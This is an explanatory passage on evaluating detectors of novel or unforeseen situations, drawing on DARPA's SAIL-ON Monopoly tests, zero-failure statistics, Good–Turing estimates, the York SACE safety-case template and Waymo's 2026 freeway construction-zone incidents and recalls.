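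Two experts have made proposals closer to this. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman favour additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, so that a company must show it can handle large-scale failures. Koopman argues that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

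## Testing a detector on situations its makers did not foresee

A test of how a detector handles surprises stops working once its makers know what the surprises are. If they learn that the detector misses a mattress on the road, they will adjust it until it catches mattresses. A better score then shows only that they fixed a known problem.

A test score can overstate how good a detector is even if its makers never see the test cases. Suppose they build ten versions, each of which would catch 80% of dangers in the long run, and try all ten on the same 50 hidden cases. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will score around 88% by luck. If the makers keep that version and report its score, they will overstate its long-run rate, which is still 80%.

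DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a call for proposals from the US defence research agency, criticises AI research in which the people who develop a solution also create the novelty used to test it. According to *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), even open-ended simulated worlds can lose their value as tests and become mere proxies once their tasks, scoring and training data settle into a fixed target.

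### Withholding a whole category of failure

Developers can partly simulate an unforeseen failure using failures they already have. They sort the failures into categories, remove one category completely, build the detector from the rest, and test it on the category they removed. They repeat this for every other category.

The worst result matters as much as the average, because a detector that catches 90% of failures in nine categories and only 10% in the tenth still averages 82%. Developers also have to keep the category withheld for testing out of every decision about the detector, including the choice of threshold.

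Testing a detector on a kind of failure withheld from its examples can show whether it depends on having seen that kind before. For example, the crude guardrail that judged software agents by their choice of tool did far worse when researchers withheld a whole area of work. StepSafe's published tests did not withhold a kind of violation, so they don't show whether StepSafe has this dependence.

Developers who withhold a category from the detector still know about it themselves. If they know that the detector will face animals on the road, they may choose a design that suits animals. The categories also come from a list, so the test covers only failures that somebody has already recorded or imagined.

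Withheld categories may also be too similar to the others. DARPA noted in 2019 that some classifiers could recognise new classes reasonably well, for example when researchers added letters to a set of images of digits. These methods did not apply to changes in the environment, the task or the goal. A good score on a withheld category is encouraging, but the detector could do much worse on a real surprise.

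### Having outsiders invent the surprises

Developers can't tune a detector to situations that someone else has kept secret from them. DARPA organised its SAIL-ON programme around this idea. Some teams wrote software to generate new situations, others built AI systems to handle them, and a government team was to test the systems independently. The programme began in November 2019 and was due to end in 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020).

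DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption about the agents, their environment or how they interact. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard.

One of the test environments was the board game Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe how the evaluation worked:

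1. An outside team's AI system plays a series of games against three simpler programs.
2. At a point that its developers don't know in advance, the evaluators change the game. They might add a third die, load one of the dice or change the colours of properties.
3. The change stays in place for the remaining games. The system has to adapt as it plays, and cannot stop to retrain.
4. The system sends a signal when it is confident that something has changed.

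Some changes matter much more than others. In Monopoly, a player has to own every property of one colour before building on any of them. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build there without buying anything else. If Boardwalk and Park Place, the only two properties of their colour, both turn lime green, the game does not change. A test with both kinds of change can show whether a system distinguishes important from harmless novelty.

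The evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties, which they kept secret. They periodically released a few that they had already used, to help the teams improve before the next round.

### How SAIL-ON scored detection

*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, uses two of the programme's standard measures: the percentage of trials in which the system correctly detects the novelty, and the detection delay, which is the number of tasks the system needs before it reports the novelty.

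A trial counts as a failure if the system raises a false alarm before the change. This prevents a system from scoring well by raising constant alarms, but it also combines false alarms and missed changes in one number. Suppose the change comes at game 50 and a system has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game. Its chance of raising none in the first 49 games is 0.99⁴⁹, or 61%, so it can't score above 61% even if it detects every change immediately.

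The measured delay also depends on when the count starts. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts from the first step at which the novelty is observable. This is a fair test of the detector, since no detector could identify a loaded die before anyone rolls it. Preventing harm, however, depends on how much time remains before the last intervention time.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a score that gives a system 1 for completing its mission, 0.5 for detecting the novelty and aborting, and 0 for failing. The partial credit suits a monitor well, because stopping safely is often the best it can do without a diagnosis.

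### The Monopoly results

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that did best on most measures in one independent evaluation. Each trial had 100 games. The three figures in each cell are for easy, medium and hard novelties.

| Kind of change | Detected by the best system | Detected by its best rival | Games the best system won |
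|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 20%, 20%, 24% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Different values, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 80%, 90%, 20% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Rearranged properties or colour sets | 52%, 32%, 32% | 3%, 13%, 20% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The system was much better at detecting changed values than other kinds of change. It recorded what it expected rents, dice and other features to be, and compared this with what happened. Its developers didn't know which values would change, but they correctly guessed that some would. In effect, they had written a list of things to check, and the system did worse on changes that were harder to express as items on a list.

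A high detection score is also weak evidence of a good response to a change. The system detected only 32% of the hard rearrangements but won 82% of its games, slightly more than the 76% it won before any change. With hard new objects or actions, it detected 48% but won only 29% of games, while the best competing system won 43%.

These results are from 2021 and are weak evidence of what current AI systems could do. They are still useful because the developers did not choose the surprises, which is rare in published tests of detectors.

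Secrecy has limits. The outsiders can invent only situations that they can imagine and their simulator allows, and the developers knew the general categories. Kejriwal and Thomas add that the evaluation relied partly on the teams' good faith, because a team could exploit software cues that revealed a change. Missing a novelty in Monopoly also can only lose a game, so the test creates no realistic pressure to intervene in time.

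Using new, unforeseen situations for each test makes results harder to compare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that open-ended tests are hard to reproduce, and that results from the same test a year apart aren't comparable if the agent can use the internet, because more information is available by then. A reasonable remedy is to run the old and new detectors on the same new cases, publish those cases, and write others for the next comparison.

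### Generating rare scenes from injury records

Accident records provide unexpected test situations that neither the developers nor the evaluators had to imagine. ASIMOV-2.0, for example, builds its scenes from hospital injury reports. Such records include odd combinations of ordinary things, and each describes something that hurt somebody.

Injury records can show whether a detector recognises a wide range of human accidents, but most of those accidents did not involve an autonomous system. Such systems can cause harm in ways that people rarely do, such as dragging a pedestrian while pulling over or blocking a fire engine with a row of waiting taxis. Records from before these systems existed would contain few examples of either.

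The records also contain no uneventful days. A detector that raised an alarm at every scene would catch every injury, so evaluators need ordinary recordings as well. A detector that uses a large model may have learned about some of the accidents from the model's training data. Evaluators could reduce this problem by using only reports written after the model's training ended.

### Four measures to ask for

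A single detection rate is not enough for any of these tests. Whoever has to approve a detector should ask for four results:

- the share of harms it catches before the last intervention time
- the full distribution of warning times
- false alarms per hour
- the harm that its interventions cause

Suppose evaluators test two detectors on the same 200 dangerous incidents and on long recordings of normal operation. The figures are invented.

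| Result | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with an alarm | 190 | 160 |
| Incidents with an alarm in time | 120 | 150 |
| False alarms per 100 hours | 1 | 0.2 |

Detector A has the better detection rate, at 95% compared with 80%, but B gives people or software more chances to prevent harm.

The difference becomes clearer when interventions can hurt people. Suppose a danger arises once in 10,000 hours, every timely alarm prevents the harm, and one in 100 unnecessary emergency stops causes an equally serious accident. On average, over 10,000 hours, A prevents 0.6 accidents but causes one through its 100 false alarms, so the system would be safer without it. B prevents 0.75 accidents and causes 0.2.

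An average warning time can also hide failures. If half the alarms come 4 seconds before the last intervention time and half come 1 second after it, the average is 1.5 seconds before, even though half the alarms are too late.

Evaluators should measure false alarms in strange but harmless conditions as well as ordinary ones. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* counts false alarms only in the original training environment, so its results can't show how a detector would react to a harmless change such as a first snowfall. To measure the harm from interventions, evaluators have to let the detector trigger the fallback, at least in simulation, and not just record its alarms.

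### What 59 successes in a row show

Suppose a detector faces 59 surprises and catches every one in time. If its true miss rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)⁵⁹.

A detector that misses 5% of dangers has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching all 59 in the test. Statisticians therefore say that catching all 59 shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than about 5%.

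Stronger claims need many more trials. A useful approximation is that n trials without a miss allow a miss rate of up to 3/n.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 5% | 59 |
| Misses at most 1% | 299 |
| Misses at most 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the number of trials needed for the 5% claim from 59 to 93. It would be wrong to fix the detector after a miss, repeat the same test and report 59 successes, because the detector's makers would already know the situations in the test.

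The trials also have to be independent. Fifty-nine videos of the same overturned truck in different weather are closer to one trial than to 59. SAIL-ON's evaluators ran several series of games for each novelty, but the repeats measure only how reliably a system detects that novelty. Even a system that detected all 50 novelties in a library could miss up to about 6% of new ones.

That 6% would apply only to novelties from the same source. The calculation gives no limit on the detector's miss rate for kinds of surprises that the inventors would never have written.

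### Estimating how often something new will happen

A log of past events can help estimate how much a catalogue leaves out. The method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, uses the number of types that appear in the log exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once / total events.

Suppose a company has logged 2,000 unusual events, and 40 of them are each the only event of their type in the log. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a type not yet in the log is 40/2,000, or 2%.

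If we compare each of the 2,000 events in the log with the other 1,999, we find 40 that have no other event of the same type. Each of those 40, or 2% of the log, would have been new to the rest of the log, so the next event should be of a new type about 2% of the time.

If the chance that an event is of a new type stays near 2%, the next 100 events have an 87% chance of including at least one new type, and a large fleet logs 100 events quickly. The 2% estimate is uncertain by at least half a percentage point in either direction, because the number of types seen once depends partly on luck.

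The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its events. The tenth entry into a closed lane is nothing new if all such entries count as one type, but it may well be new if each arrangement of cones is a separate type. Companies could make their catalogues look more complete by using broad categories, so an assessor should examine the categories before relying on the estimate. The estimate is also reliable only if the company noticed and logged the events and the future resembles the past. Expanding to a new city or opening freeway routes could quickly make it too low.

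**Neither estimate indicates how severe a new type of event will be.** It could be as harmless as an inflatable snowman on the pavement or as dangerous as a flooded underpass. In the 59 trials, missing an event that causes a scratch counts the same as missing one that causes a death. Designers still need a fallback that limits the harm, however rare new events seem to be.

### Arguing the case to an assessor

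Developers who want approval for a system have to combine such evidence into an argument, which engineers call a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) provides a template that covers operation outside the intended context.

The template splits the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into two claims, one for operation inside the intended conditions and one, G7, for operation outside them. G7 depends on three further claims, which the table applies to one of York's examples, a car that meets a flash flood.

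| Claim | What the developers have to show | For the flooded road |
|---|---|---|
| G7.1 | The system is aware when it is leaving its intended conditions | The car recognises the water early enough to stop |
| G7.2 | It has a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside them | It stops before the water, even if it can't measure the depth |
| G7.3 | It stays safe whenever it crosses the boundary | It doesn't hand control to someone who isn't ready |

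For G7.1, developers must examine what happens if the system recognises the boundary too early, too late, mistakenly or not at all. The system may also switch back and forth near the boundary, or continue to act as if it were outside the boundary after it has returned. Hawkins and colleagues recommend safety margins because sensors are imperfect. For example, a drone that can fly safely in winds of 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. They also note that tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so developers may need simulations and analysis as well.

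Handing over to a person is one possible strategy for G7.2, but Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. A handover that begins at the edge of the flood would be far too late.

The template requires developers to describe the important features of the world outside the intended conditions and analyse the dangers there. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the features they can imagine. For an unprecedented situation, the argument therefore has to depend mostly on G7.2. Developers can support G7.2 by testing the fallback against dangers whose cause the system can't identify, instead of trying to list every cause.

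G7 also doesn't cover the many surprises that happen inside the intended conditions. Waymo intended its cars to drive on freeways, where roadworks are common. An unfamiliar arrangement of cones there would normally come under a different claim in the template, that the developers have sufficiently reduced the risk from all hazardous scenarios. A catalogue alone can't establish that claim. Tests with withheld categories and an estimate of unseen types would at least show the assessor how incomplete the catalogue might be.

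The guidance covers individual systems and work done before deployment. A company with thousands of cars also needs an argument about how it will notice that many of them are making the same mistake.

### Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes without treating the closures as emergencies. The company had to detect the problem across the fleet, by recognising the pattern from the incidents.

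| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in which cars enter planned construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo then restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall covering 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | It begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed lanes |
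| 6 November | Waymo changes its software; a car tries to pass a police traffic break |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The restriction becomes public, and Waymo pauses freeway driving nationally |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The June repair combined specific and general measures. According to NHTSA, the new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed a car whenever it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, which could help even in an unfamiliar layout. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the software by 29 June.

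KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo over "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which continued despite Waymo's earlier restrictions and corrections. The department's restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

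The department's order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The November recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. When Waymo filed the recalls, it had already fixed the problem with hand signals but had no final remedy for closed lanes.

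Potter writes that three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, the day before the software change of 6 November. Rivers reports that the recall documents list three incidents on 9 November. If these are the same incidents, the recall documents are probably the better source, which would mean the change did not prevent them.

### How soon a fleet monitor could have raised the alarm

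Waymo's safety committee reacted quickly to some of the incidents. It met the day after the seven entries in May. In April, its review began nine days after the first event in Phoenix and one day after five more events. In the autumn, the incidents continued for up to five weeks before the software change. Cars were still using freeways in California three days after the change.

A simple count could have shown fairly early that the June repair wasn't enough. If Waymo had expected one incident every 100 days after the repair, it would have expected 0.37 incidents in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November, when there were actually eight. The chance of three or more would have been about 0.6% if incidents happened independently, so the third incident would already have been strong evidence that the repair had failed.

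This monitor would not need an explanation of why the cars entered the lanes. It would have to count incidents involving several cars at the same closure as one piece of evidence, because they probably share a cause. It would also have to adjust for how much the fleet drives, because one incident every 100 days could be good for 4,000 cars but terrible for ten.

The appropriate response to such an alarm is a fallback for the whole fleet. Suspending freeway driving prevents further entries whatever the software fault is, and Waymo could have suspended it again in October. Doing so makes the service less useful and might lead to more driving on ordinary streets.

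### Do the repeats show that adding cases one by one fails?

There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. This is a poor result after a recall, but the June software may still have helped. The figures don't account for how many closures the cars passed, and the rate per closure may have fallen if freeway service had grown. Rivers mentions no incidents between the June repair and October, so the software may also have worked for the closures the cars met that summer.

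Waymo fixed its problem with closed lanes separately from others. Since December 2025, its recalls have also covered problems with school buses, flooded roads and officers directing traffic. Each fix can be worthwhile without making the next unforeseen problem much less likely.

Hogan is more optimistic about this approach in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. He argues that robotaxis will have to solve social situations as they come, as people do, and will improve "recall by recall". A fleet has an advantage over human drivers here, because one software update can improve every car.

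But Hogan's experience suggests that people rely on more than a growing list of cases. When he first came across a police traffic break, he didn't know what it was, yet he slowed down and stayed behind the officers without needing an earlier mistake to learn from. A general rule to slow down and keep back when emergency vehicles are behaving strangely would cover many situations that nobody has listed, although it would cause some unnecessary delays.

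According to Potter, Waymo describes the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and says it took public feedback seriously while working on fixes. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, the company calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". It also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers, and reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents.

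The crash record matters, but it is mostly evidence about ordinary driving. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle roadworks badly. Eleven incidents without an injury are also a small sample. By the same calculation as for the 59 trials, they are compatible with an injury in up to 24% of such incidents. The description "isolated" is hard to reconcile with seven cars making the same kind of mistake on one day.

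California could test the next repair on closures that Waymo's engineers have not seen, with outsiders choosing the layouts. Passing 59 closures without entering any would not be enough, because it would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. At a 5% rate, a fleet that encountered 1,000 closures a week would enter 50 of them. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the cars would have to pass 2,995 closures without entering any. Simulation could provide that many, but layouts that differ only in cone spacing would count as far fewer tests.
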